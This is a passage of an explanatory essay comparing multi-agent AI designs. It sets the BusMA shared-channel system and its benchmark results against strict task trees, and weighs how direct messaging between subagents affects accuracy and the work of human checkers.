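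### A shared channel instead of a hub

A designer can also let workers message each other directly instead of through the parent. *BusMA* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a shared channel called the Bus. Each worker has its own tools, such as web search or running code, and a description of its peers. It can send any of them a message labelled as a discussion, a challenge, guidance or a request for explanation, but it doesn't share its private reasoning.

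A *Chair* replaces the parent. It receives the question, chooses which worker to contact first and writes the final answer, but it doesn't divide the task in advance and has no tools. The workers' messages to one another don't go through the Chair, but the Bus keeps a copy of every message. The Chair can read the full history whenever a worker contacts it, so it can look for unresolved disagreements and missing evidence.

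Peng and colleagues compared BusMA with systems that route communication through a manager or a router. They tested the systems on twelve sets of 200 questions on images, mathematics and general knowledge, and on the GAIA benchmark, whose 165 questions require web browsing, reading files and running code.

| Test | Best rival system | BusMA |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve question sets, DeepSeek-V3 | 63.8% | 68.6% |
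| Twelve question sets, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.8% | 76.3% |
| GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.2% | 48.5% |

BusMA's gains are consistent but modest. Its lead on GAIA is seven questions, and with each model, at least one rival beat it on three of the twelve sets.

These comparisons involve whole systems that differ in many ways, so Peng and colleagues also replaced the Chair with a manager that assigns tasks and collects results, and stopped the workers from talking to one another. Accuracy fell from 76.0 to 71.5 percent on visual puzzles, from 79.0 to 72.0 on mathematics with images, and from 69.5 to 68.0 on graduate-level science questions. Each set has 200 questions, so the losses are nine, fourteen and three questions.

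This test changed both the manager's instructions and the contact between workers, so we can't tell which mattered more. The example that Peng and colleagues describe in most detail has only one worker, which wrote and ran code. It solved a geometry problem by arguing with the Chair, and both made mistakes on the way. The tasks typically involved only two or three agents, so part of the gain may come from letting a parent and child question each other, which strong HCH already allows.

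BusMA also failed in a way that direct contact couldn't prevent. When asked which of several molecules has a certain symmetry, the web worker searched and wrongly picked triisopropyl borate. The Chair had no search tool to check the claim, so it chose the option the worker had presented most confidently. Peng and colleagues list the spread of errors through the shared memory as a core limitation.

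### What a connection costs

Connecting a child to her siblings can make her task a little less clear. A child who works apart has one question and one reader. A relay doesn't change this, because the news about the rating is part of her question. With pointers, she also has to decide what to open and when to stop reading. If siblings can write to her, she has to decide whose needs come first, and a challenge from one of them may take time from her own question.

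Connections also affect how much a checker has to read. In a strict tree, one person can check the contract child's work by reading her question, the contract and her answer, and judging whether the answer follows. A relay from the ratings child adds a sentence to the question, which the checker can take as given and leave for whoever checks the ratings child to verify.

With pointers, the checker also needs to know which texts the child opened and whether she should have opened others. But closed pointers can make checking easier, because a plan such as "find the current rating in #2, then look in #1 for clauses that depend on it" works for any borrower. Ought proposes storing and reusing answers of this kind, so a checker might have to approve the plan only once.

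Free conversation is the hardest to check. If ten siblings each send a 100-token message to each of the others, the exchange totals 9,000 tokens, and a checker who can read 6,000 can't see all of it. Splitting it among several checkers brings back the tree's original problem, because a misleading message and the conclusion that relied on it may go to different checkers.

The case for direct contact is strongest when the parent can't predict what information the subtasks will need to share. A worker who gets stuck often has a better idea of what she is missing than a parent who wrote the question before the work began. A fact can also get lost each time it is passed on, which happens once in a direct message but twice on the way to a sibling in a strict tree and four times on the way to a cousin. The TeamGym and SAIGE results suggest that siblings gain more than they lose from seeing one another's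 work.

The strict tree is better when several children answer the same question and the parent wants their errors to be independent, or when a person must be able to check each step. It is also safer if one worker may be persuasive and wrong, because her claim reaches only the parent. This matters especially to alignment researchers, who designed the tree to produce small steps that a careful person can judge.

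Few tasks require a choice between complete isolation and open conversation. For the loan question, the parent could ask the ratings child first, then give the contract child the new grade and a pointer to the letters. This takes one more turn than asking both at once, and a checker can still judge the two answers separately. When several subagents write one program, though, each keeps discovering things about its own part that the others need, so a shared channel is probably worth the extra reading, provided that the system keeps every message.
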